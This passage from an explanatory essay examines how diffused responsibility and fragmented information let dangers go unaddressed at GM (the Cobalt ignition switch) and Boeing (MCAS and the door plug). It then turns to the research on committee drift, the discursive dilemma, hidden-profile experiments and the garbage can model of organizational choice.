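In March 2014, GM asked Valukas to investigate. In about 70 days his firm held some 350 interviews, a few of them six to eight hours long, and searched executives' hard drives and the company's servers and paper files. He testified to the House committee that he had found nobody who had information about the Cobalt, believed it concerned safety and deliberately withheld it. Canadian HR Reporter's *Pattern of 'incompetence and neglect' but no conspiracy* reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, also said there was no evidence that any employee had made a trade-off between safety and cost.

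The inquiry described what psychologists would call *diffused responsibility*, in which many people share a duty and each assumes it is someone else's. One witness demonstrated the "GM salute", arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, described the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan but leaves with no intention of carrying it out. In July 2012, a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. They answered that the engineers were still looking for a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

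Fear also kept people quiet, as it can even when people know whose job it is to speak. Steven Oakley, a GM employee, told the inquiry that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed the company had forced his predecessor out for doing so.

The committees left many documents. Those for 2004 and 2005 describe the fault, proposed fixes and the reasons for rejecting them, including "tooling cost and piece prices are too high", a phrase read out at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. The U.S. House of Representatives (2014) published slides prepared for the recall committee after its December 2013 meeting. The slides are much more explicit, listing 23 allegations that front airbags had failed to open, identifying low switch torque as a possible root cause and proposing a safety recall.

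Valukas could therefore find an official rationale for leaving the switch alone, but not the person who had chosen to do so. This is partly because the committees considered one remedy at a time. Nobody in 2004 or 2005 asked any group to approve leaving hundreds of thousands of cars on the road with airbags that might not work. The recall process was better defined. Three people at its first meeting, including a company lawyer, decided whether a problem went further, and three vice presidents made the final decision. In 2005 the switch problem got no further than the first meeting.

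Barra's statement about cost is accurate in a narrow sense, because most of the engineers who weighed cost did not think safety was at stake, even though the performance manager had told them it was.

The absence of a written trade-off is also weak evidence that nobody made one, given GM's history. Jennings and Trautman describe a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer, Edward Ivey, valued a human life at $200,000 and put the cost of fatal fuel fires at $2.40 per car. A company lawyer warned in 1981 that Ivey's documents were among the most damaging GM could have to produce. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against GM in a case that relied on the memo, though the judge later reduced it. Anyone at GM who remembered that verdict had good reason not to write such a calculation down.

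### What critics thought Valukas had missed

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the Valukas report "an elaborate whitewash" in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014). The Center said that engineers had designed both a long and a short plunger in 2001, and that Valukas had interviewed nobody about why GM chose the short one. If so, the inquiry should have started one decision earlier, with the choice of plunger.

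In a letter to Valukas two weeks later, the Center for Auto Safety accused him of building GM a defence against criminal charges. It objected most to his finding that GM's staff did not regard stalls as a safety problem. In May 2004, six months before the first Cobalt inquiry, GM's recall committee had approved a safety recall of some SUVs because they could stall. Engineers may have thought the Cobalt was different, because the SUV recall followed more than a year of pressure from NHTSA and the SUV fault could also stop the engine from restarting. But senior people at GM had still agreed in writing that a stall could cause a crash.

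GM's later admissions support the Center on this point. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated fault in the power steering and accepted that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. Many people at GM had known since 2004 that the ignition switch caused the same loss, but the company did not recall the cars for the switch.

The letter also gives reason to doubt that the trooper's findings had been completely lost in the files. NHTSA asked GM about the Wisconsin crash in May 2007, and the head of Product Investigations replied in June. The Center found no sign that Valukas had asked her whether she had reviewed it.

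New Economic Perspectives' *Valukas Assumes GM's Reported Quality Was Real despite 13.8 Million Recalls* (2014) argued that Valukas's firm, Jenner & Block, had a disabling conflict of interest. The 2015 agreement with prosecutors does list Valukas and two colleagues from the firm as GM's attorneys. But prosecutors also credited GM with a "swift and robust" internal investigation that gave them a steady flow of facts. The inquiry seems to have been more reliable about what happened than about people's intentions.

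### What GM admitted in 2015

Prosecutors charged GM with concealing a safety defect from NHTSA. They also charged it with wire fraud, because dealers had kept selling used cars with the switch under GM's safety certification. GM admitted that some employees had known since about spring 2012 that the switch could disable airbags. Federal rules required the company to report a safety defect within five working days, but it took about 20 months.

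During that time, managers and lawyers discussed the switch "offline", outside the normal recall process. They wanted to have an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a complete explanation before they told the regulator or the public. In October 2012, GM staff, including the company's safety director, assured NHTSA that they handled safety problems methodically and efficiently, but did not mention the switch.

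These admissions are hard to reconcile with Valukas's testimony that nobody had knowingly withheld safety information. No court tested the admissions at trial. GM had strong reasons to settle, but little reason to confess to more than prosecutors could prove.

GM forfeited $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the agreement. They charged no individual, although the agreement protected only GM and its subsidiaries. They had limited legal grounds for charging individuals, because Congress had set no criminal penalty for reporting a defect late and the duty to report belonged to the company. No employee was authorized to tell NHTSA about a safety defect until the three vice presidents had voted that one existed.

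### How much of the delay one engineer explains

Valukas's report blames the problem, and the years it went unresolved, largely on "a single engineer", DeGiorgio, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). Fortune (2014) reports that DeGiorgio denies doing anything wrong.

If he had rejected the switch in 2002, the Ion and Cobalt would probably not have had this defect. His approval explains a great deal, but not why GM let one person make that choice. Patient Safety Solutions' *Lessons from the General Motors Recall Analysis* (2014) suggests asking how often other GM engineers approved parts that missed their specifications. If they did so regularly, his decision would look less like a personal lapse and more like the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

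The unchanged part number explains much of the confusion between 2007 and 2013. If the changed part had been given a new number, Sprague could have confirmed his suspicion by looking it up. But GM had documented the change internally, and other engineers knew about it. A note from March 2007, in the file of another inquiry into the Ion, recorded that DeGiorgio had increased the plunger's force. The investigators didn't learn of the change because he misinformed them and because nobody who knew about it was in touch with them.

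His change to the switch cannot explain the inaction of 2004 and 2005, because he had not made it yet. It also explains little of the inaction after May 2012, because investigators then knew which earlier cars had weak switches and could have recalled them, even though they were still puzzled that later cars were unaffected.

The puzzle was solved on April 29, 2013, when a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia showed DeGiorgio X-rays of an old and a new switch. He denied knowing of any change. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. By his own account, he told two supervisors, who advised him to leave it to the legal department. GM's investigator then paused his work while an outside expert hired for the lawsuit examined the same question. In June, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a 2007 Cobalt whose airbag did not open.

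Valukas's word "impenetrable" fits the committees of 2004 and 2005 much better than the last months before the recall, when prosecutors could identify the people responsible for the delay by job title. The switch entered the recall process on November 5, 2013. Two days later, GM staff told NHTSA that the company now took an average of 13 days to get from that stage to a decision. The director of the process agreed to postpone the case from November to December, and then told one of the three vice presidents that "we aren't ready for a decision". The vice presidents voted for a recall on January 31, 2014, 87 days after the switch entered the process.

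## How did small changes and delegated certification hide the danger of Boeing's MCAS?

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. On two aircraft, a false sensor reading made it do so repeatedly until the crew lost control and the aircraft crashed. GM took years to connect a loose switch with airbags that failed to open, but Boeing's engineers discussed most of the causes of these crashes at a meeting in June 2016, more than two years before the first one, and concluded that pilots could cope.

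### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. According to the House Transportation Committee, the old engines already hung only 17 inches above the ground because of the original 1967 design. Boeing therefore mounted the new ones higher and further forward.

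This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle of attack tended to raise the nose even further. Pilots also felt the control column slacken in a high-speed "wind-up turn", a test manoeuvre in which FAA rules require the force on the column to change smoothly.

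Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to the MCAS software. When a sensor near the nose registered a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concludes that MCAS originally served mainly to meet the handling rules at high speed.

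Boeing had already installed a system called MCAS on an Air Force tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, had limited power to move the nose and switched off when a pilot pulled back on the stick. By the time of the crashes, the MAX version had none of these safeguards.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The original MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, when the aircraft was both at a high angle of attack and under a strong g-force, as in a hard turn. A broken sensor in level flight would not have met both conditions.

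Boeing's engineers assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, so they rated the failure "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". A catastrophic failure is one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Under FAA safety principles, no single broken part should be able to cause one, so the higher rating would have called for a second sensor.

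The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognize a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these times. It also pointed out that a test pilot knows which fault is coming, while an airline pilot on a routine flight isn't expecting one.

Each MAX had two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. The sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can damage them. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also checked designs on the FAA's behalf asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" or checked the sensor's data. MCAS did not check the data, and Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

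The largest change to MCAS came after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, the program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a new version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old limit. It could also act at 1g, the load of ordinary level flight, so a single false reading was now enough to set it off.

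The higher limit also made the pilot's reaction time matter much more. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or slightly more than one degree in four seconds. Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome that much movement. The old limit would have stopped the stabilizer after little more than two seconds, but the new one let it keep moving for more than nine.

MCAS could move the stabilizer by more than 2.5 degrees in total. As the FAA (2020) explains, a pilot could counter MCAS with a switch that adjusts the stabilizer electrically, but releasing the switch reset the system. If the sensor still gave a false high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. Each movement was a fixed amount regardless of the stabilizer's position, so the movements could add up to more than the crew could counter with the control column.

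In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot noticed MCAS working against his adjustments during a low-speed manoeuvre. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor recommended a closer look. When someone asked what MCAS would do if the sensor data were faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that it would shut down immediately. Another wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning a stabilizer far out of position, but didn't consider this a safety issue.

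At the meeting on June 22, participants discussed a sensor that wrongly showed a high angle and recorded "No need to redesign to address this." Boeing later told the House Transportation Committee that its experts had considered repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and judged that crews could manage it with familiar techniques. The experts summarized their reasoning in an email, but Boeing never put it in the formal certification records.

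This judgement did not account for the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, which also set off a stall warning and produced wrong airspeed and altitude displays. US accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all these signals together. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. It activated four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed the following March.

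Boeing recorded the 2.5-degree limit in an internal specification dated the same day as the approval, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe how MCAS now worked at low speed. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in test flights. Both accounts may be true, since an engineer reviewing the safety papers might not have attended those briefings or flights.

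### Who checked the design for the FAA

Under *delegated certification*, a regulator authorizes a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has used some form of delegation for more than 50 years and set up its current program for whole companies in 2005. The aim was to let companies approve familiar, low-risk designs while the FAA concentrated on new or safety-critical ones.

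Boeing submitted certification plans for the MAX explaining how it would show that the aircraft met the rules. The FAA decided which documents and findings to review itself and which to delegate. For delegated items, Boeing engineers called *authorized representatives* examined the evidence and decided on the FAA's behalf whether it was sufficient. The FAA then issued the certificate, relying partly on their findings.

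Most of the lines of supervision that control-structure analysis tries to map ran inside Boeing. Authorized representatives were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing employed them, and a Boeing vice president headed their unit. A representative with a concern first had to try to resolve it within the unit. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only to clarify an agreed method of showing compliance, and the representative then had to file a summary of the conversation. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of representatives reported "undue pressure".

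The FAA office that supervised Boeing's certification unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while the unit had about 1,500 people. The office was also responsible for Boeing's other airliners, with two technical staff for each program.

At first the FAA kept the authority to approve the most important documents on MCAS. It retained the stabilizer safety analysis in April 2015, but in December 2016 it accepted a revised version and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the safety analysis for the automatic flight controls because some information needed correcting, but authorized Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016, and it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

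Delegation alone does not seem to explain the failure. Most aviation authorities use it, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but the FAA's engineers did not always prevail. On another MAX issue, protecting the rudder cable from engine debris, FAA management overruled 13 of its own technical experts and five other officials.

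### Why nobody examined MCAS as a whole

The MAX was legally a modified version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. The rules for such aircraft require a manufacturer to examine each change and the areas it affects. Adding MCAS didn't alter the angle-of-attack sensors, so Boeing could leave them out of the assessment. But the danger came from the old sensors' effect on the new software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

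The panel found that Boeing had never submitted a safety assessment of MCAS as one complete function. Boeing had spread the description across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and had reused parts of the old analysis without checking them well enough. FAA staff knew something about MCAS, but the information had reached separate groups in fragments. The panel concluded that staff could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

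The chance of a hazardous failure had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing expected a failure to be hazardous only in certain flight conditions that the aircraft would rarely be in, so it multiplied the chance of the system failing by one in a thousand. The system could then meet the requirement even if its chance of failing was as high as one in ten thousand. The panel objected that this was not a standard use of the one-in-a-thousand figure, which it thought was meant for choosing test flights. Both accidents began in ordinary flight shortly after take-off.

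Teal, the chief project engineer, told House investigators that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had once reacted dangerously slowly. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said of the program's engineers, who reported to the heads of their own specialties.

Unlike the gradual acceptance of O-ring damage at NASA, the approval of MCAS can be traced to a date, a meeting and two named approvers. But one of them, Teal, says he did not understand what he was approving. His account also protects him, because if he never knew of the danger, he cannot have ignored it. Even so, it is an admission that the person responsible for the design had not learned some of its most basic features.

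### Did Boeing conceal the danger?

The House Transportation Committee accuses Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Its best evidence concerns a 2012 simulator session in which two test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating, because some pilots might not recognize the problem quickly enough.

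Boeing kept the lower rating but repeated the test result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. House investigators found no sign that any of them had told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

The session tested the four-second assumption directly in a violent manoeuvre, and one of the two pilots failed to meet it. It did not include the alarms that a broken sensor would cause, so the crews of the crashed aircraft faced a more confusing situation. They also had less reason to expect trouble.

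Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In notes from a 2013 meeting, employees warned that if they emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the stabilizer automatically. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

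Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that some of Boeing's communications did so. It also concedes that it is hard to know whether Boeing's silence about the test data and its removal of MCAS from pilot manuals were deliberate deception or poor judgement. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of the case against Boeing rests on the company's own emails.

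In 2017, Boeing made a clearer decision to leave a known fault in place. It had intended every MAX to have an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August, three months after the aircraft entered service, Boeing documented that the alert did not work on most of the planes, a share that eventually exceeded 80 percent. An authorized representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not publicly acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

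Vaughan's structural secrecy therefore explains the scattered safety papers well, but it does not explain the 2013 plan, in which employees wrote down a reason for describing MCAS differently to outsiders.

### The criminal cases

About three hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA. He asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual because it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about the redesign. Leverkuhn and Teal both thought someone should have told him, but neither was certain anyone had.

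In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that set pilot training. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including compensation to airlines and victims' families. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the agreement. They said senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

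A grand jury indicted Forkner that October. Prosecutors relied on messages from November 2016, in which he told a colleague that MCAS was acting at low speed in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him of wire fraud.

The verdict means that prosecutors failed to prove that Forkner committed fraud, not that the FAA received the information it needed. It also makes it harder to treat him as the explanation for what happened. He did not design MCAS, choose the single sensor or approve the redesign, and the FAA could have learned about the redesign from many other people.

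The case against Boeing continued after his ended. In May 2024, four months after the door plug accident, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. Prosecutors then reached a new agreement with the company that required no guilty plea. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge without a trial at the prosecutors' request, although he doubted that this served the public interest. Relatives of the victims appealed.

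### The door plug and the missing record

The door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 on January 5, 2024, as the aircraft climbed through about 14,830 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The NTSB found that the plug was missing its four bolts and had moved upward by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free. A routine preflight inspection would not have revealed the movement.

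Without the removal record, nobody from quality assurance inspected the closed plug. Boeing employees also misapplied a separate procedure for marking work they had to postpone during the rivet repairs. The NTSB thought correct use of it might have given someone a chance to notice the missing bolts. A photograph from Boeing shows the plug closed without them.

Investigators also had to reconstruct when the plug was open, and for some periods they could not determine its position. Opening a plug was an unusual job, and nobody with experience of it was on duty when workers opened or closed this one.

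An honest statement or a completed form could have told investigators who opened the plug. In the MCAS case, investigators had the emails, the test results and the names of the approvers, but they had no assessment of how a surprised crew would handle a false reading, several alarms and repeated stabilizer movements all at once. No witness could supply one, because Boeing had never done one.

Knowing the worker's name would explain little about the door plug accident, because its causes were spread across several parts of Boeing and the FAA. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that such an accident "only happens when there are multiple system failures" (OPB, 2025). The FAA had accepted Boeing's earlier attempts to fix its parts-removal process, although they did not work. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* describes the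 problems as "repetitive and systemic".

The danger of MCAS depended on how several parts worked together, so it was harder to find than the missing bolts, which one proper inspection of the closed plug could have revealed. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves pilots enough control to recover. Boeing and the FAA also reviewed the safety of MCAS as an integrated system, and found another, extremely rare computer fault that could move the stabilizer and required pilots to react in time.

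## How can sensible steps add up to an outcome nobody chose?

At NASA, GM and Boeing, investigators found a few people who hid things and many more whose decisions had seemed reasonable at the time. Each case contains both, so it is hard to judge how much harm the reasonable decisions could have done without any concealment. Invented examples, a theorem and laboratory experiments help because in them everyone can be honest by design and the group can still reach an outcome that no member intended. They cannot establish that this happened in a particular company, and someone who wanted a particular outcome could often exploit the same mechanisms.

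### A limit that moves with each approval

Suppose a factory lets a seal lose 1 millimetre of rubber before replacing it. Its reviewers follow a rule that sounds cautious, accepting up to 10 percent more wear than they last accepted. If every request is for the full 10 percent, each approval multiplies the limit by 1.1.

| Approval | New limit | Increase on the last limit | Increase on the original limit |
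|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 mm | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 1.61 mm | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 2.59 mm | 10% | 159% |

Ten approvals, each allowing 10% more wear than the last, permit about 2.6 times the original wear (1.1 to the tenth power). The reviewers would have refused that figure if anyone had requested it at the start. No meeting minutes record its approval, because each form compares the new level only with the previous one.

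NASA's approvals of O-ring damage followed a similar pattern, although the damage did not grow at a steady rate. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described accidents in general as the end of such a drift. Boeing's MCAS does not fit this pattern, because its limit rose in one large step.

The factory's files would hold ten signed forms, all accurate. Anyone could work out the total change in a minute by comparing the first form with the last, but nobody would have had a reason to. A reviewer could honestly defend every form she signed, and one who joined after the sixth approval might never have known the original limit.

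Someone who wanted 2.6 millimetres from the beginning could produce the same ten forms by splitting one large request into small ones. Steps that all fall just under 10 percent look suspicious, but honest people may also ask for as much as a rule allows. An early document that mentions the final figure, such as an order for parts designed to wear by 2.6 millimetres, would be much better evidence of a plan, as would a refused request for 15 percent that was resubmitted as two requests for 7.5 percent.

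### Majorities that contradict one another

In another invented case, three reviewers must decide whether to recall a car part. Company policy requires a recall if the part can fail in normal use and a failure would endanger people.

| | Can it fail in normal use? | Would a failure endanger people? | Recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
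| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three reviewers is consistent, but the majority votes that the part can fail and that a failure would be dangerous, then votes against the recall that those two findings imply. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general version the *discursive dilemma*.

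B and C did choose the outcome here, but no reviewer holds the committee's combined position. If there were three conditions instead of two, and each reviewer rejected a different one, every condition would still pass by two votes to one. A committee that voted only on the conditions would then order a recall that all three reviewers considered unjustified.

It is natural to hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that none can, for any group of two or more people who judge two independent propositions and whether both are true. They considered rules that meet these conditions:

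- The rule works for any combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are complete and consistent (*universal domain*).
- It gives every member the same weight (*anonymity*).
- It settles each proposition from the members' votes on that proposition alone, and by the same standard for all propositions (*systematicity*).
- The group always ends up with an answer to every question, and its answers never contradict each other (*completeness* and *consistency*).

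No rule meets all of these conditions. The table proves this for three people. If members count equally and the same standard applies to every proposition, whether the committee accepts a proposition can depend only on how many votes it gets. Two reviewers accept that the part can fail, two accept that a failure would be dangerous, and two accept that these claims are not both true. If two votes are enough, the committee accepts three statements that cannot all be true. Otherwise, it must reject all three, and so declare that the part cannot fail, that a failure would be harmless, and that the part can fail dangerously.

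A committee can therefore avoid the problem only by relaxing at least one of the conditions. Majority voting works when members' opinions are similar enough in structure, but nobody can guarantee that, and choosing members to ensure it removes much of the reason for having several. If the committee stops giving members equal weight but keeps the other conditions, it must adopt all of one member's judgements.

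If the committee gives up systematicity, it can vote on the two premises and deduce the answer. It then recalls the part even though two of the three reviewers oppose the recall, and whoever words the premises gains influence over the result. If it gives up completeness, it can vote on the recall alone, but it then has no collective reasons for its decision. It could also require unanimity, but in this example it would then have no position on anything. Or it can tolerate the contradiction, as many committees probably do without noticing.

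An investigator's findings depend on which votes the secretary recorded. With full minutes, the investigator can see the contradiction at once. If the secretary recorded only "no recall", a later reader will look for the committee's reason, but there isn't one. Interviews could make matters worse. B would say that the part was faulty but harmless, and C that it was dangerous but sound, so the investigator might suspect a poorly coordinated cover-up.

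Notes that the reviewers made before the meeting could clear them. But if B had privately written that a failure might kill someone, the dilemma would no longer explain his vote. Who chose the procedure would also matter, because a chair who already knew the three opinions could get a recall by having the reviewers vote on the premises, or avoid one by having them vote only on the conclusion. The theorem applies only loosely to a company like GM, where committee members seem to have nodded in agreement more often than they voted.

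### Facts that stay with the people who know them

In psychology, a group faces a *hidden profile* when the best option looks inferior to each member and only their combined information would reveal its merits. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges. Candidate A has six strengths and three faults, and candidate B has three strengths and six faults. Every judge knows all of A's faults and all of B's strengths, but only two of A's strengths and two of B's faults, so B looks better to each of them. Combining their lists would not help if they forgot which points they had in common, because A's three faults would count as nine and its six strengths as only six.

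Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tried this with university students. The students met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. The researchers wrote 16 items about each candidate. Candidate A had eight favourable, four neutral and four unfavourable items, while B and C each had four favourable, eight neutral and four unfavourable.

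In some groups, every member read the full description. In the others, each member read all four unfavourable items about A but only two of the favourable ones, and no two members got the same two. Together, the members of these groups still had the full description. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have information they didn't. They collected the descriptions before the discussion, so members had to rely on memory.

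Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion did not correct members' first impressions, and support for A fell slightly, from 25 to 20 percent of members in one version of the experiment and from 21 to 17 percent in the other. In the second version, the researchers had split early support between B and C, expecting the disagreement to bring out more information, but the split made no significant difference. All seven groups with divided information that chose A happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

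Part of Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a fact has an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning it. A fact known to all four members will then come up 76 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. After the discussions, members of divided groups remembered more of the winner's strengths, which most of them had read beforehand, but not significantly more of its weaknesses.

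Later research confirmed the basic finding. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies from 25 years of research. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task* reports its finding that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information. Professionals show at least part of the same bias. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three physicians discussing two hypothetical patients also brought up shared facts more often and earlier than facts that only one of them knew.

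A group may choose badly even when its members share all their information. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job applicants, then had them read the record of a discussion that contained all the information. They still hardly ever found the best applicant, apparently because they judged the new facts according to the preference they had already formed. Later experiments suggest that this tendency alone would make almost half of groups fail.

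When an organization fails in this way, each fact is usually on file somewhere, but no document connects them. The minutes may be long and dwell on what everyone already knew. A participant can truthfully say that the discussion was thorough, that she mentioned whatever seemed relevant and that nobody told her the rest. GM fit this description until 2012, when engineers connected what the company knew about stalls with what it knew about airbags.

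In each of these experiments, somebody did have a hidden plan. Stasser and Titus chose what each participant would read so that most groups would pick the wrong candidate. A transcript of the discussion would look the same if the facts had been divided by accident, so an investigator has to find out how they came to be divided and whether anyone who had all of them took steps to keep them apart. Boeing's 2013 notes about describing MCAS differently to outsiders are evidence of this kind.

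### Choices that leave the problem behind

A committee can also make a decision without dealing with the problem that seemed to require it. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) tried to explain this in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, which concerns organizations where goals are unclear, members do not fully understand the organization's methods, and people drift in and out of decisions. They mainly had universities in mind but thought every organization is partly like this some of the time.

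"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" describes four separate streams that meet in a decision: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions on which people expect a decision, such as hiring someone or signing a contract. Problems may concern anything from pay to a current crisis. People often have solutions ready before they know what to use them for, and participants have other demands on their time. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which participants throw whatever problems and solutions they have at hand, so what a decision achieves depends a great deal on timing.

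Their computer simulation had ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems, and ran for twenty periods. One choice and two problems arrived in each of the first ten periods. In every period, each decision maker gave a fixed amount of effort, called energy, to the available choice that seemed closest to completion. Unsolved problems also moved to the choice that seemed closest to completion. The program made a choice once the energy spent on it matched the total needed for all the problems then attached to it.

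A choice could solve the problems attached to it ("resolution"), be made before any problem became attached to it ("oversight"), or be made after its problems had moved to another choice ("flight"). Cohen and his co-authors simulated 324 combinations of workload, arrival order, distribution of energy, and rules about which people and problems could reach which choices. On average, the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices and left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved.

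Only 40 percent of the choices the simulated decision makers made solved a problem. The figure rose to 55 percent under the lightest workload, when they had three times the energy they needed. In hierarchies, important choices were the least likely to solve a problem. Of those that arrived early, 86 percent solved nothing, compared with 54 percent of unimportant choices that arrived early.

These figures are weaker evidence about real organizations than they seem. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that its decision makers moved in lockstep, whereas the verbal theory describes loose encounters. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator*, found the same when everyone had access to every choice.

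Fioretti and Lomi (2008) explain in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* that the rule about energy sends everyone to the same choice at once. When the problems leave that choice, the people leave too, and the program can then record a decision with nobody present. The code represents all solutions with a single number, normally 0.6, which reduces the energy that people supply.

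Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, called the critics' programme for rescuing the theory alien to the spirit of the original work. According to Fioretti and Lomi, he also defended the shared movement as intentional, because people in organizations often meet the same problems repeatedly. But the original article had presented this movement as a finding from the simulation, and it cannot be a finding if it was built into the program.

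Fioretti and Lomi wrote a new version of the garbage can model in which people, problems, solutions and occasions for deciding move independently. It confirmed five of the eight original conclusions, including that most decisions solve no problem. Their explanation is that a person, an occasion and a solution come together by chance more often than the same three plus a problem.

A laboratory experiment with people is a better test of the behaviour the model assumes. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) had 64 people in 16 groups play a smaller version on computers, with 16 problems and a reward that depended on how many their group solved. The groups solved an average of 2.98 problems and did not improve over ten rounds. They made 62 percent of their choices by flight or oversight, compared with 60 percent in the matching simulation. About 57 percent of individual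 moves followed the original rule of working on whatever seemed nearest to completion.

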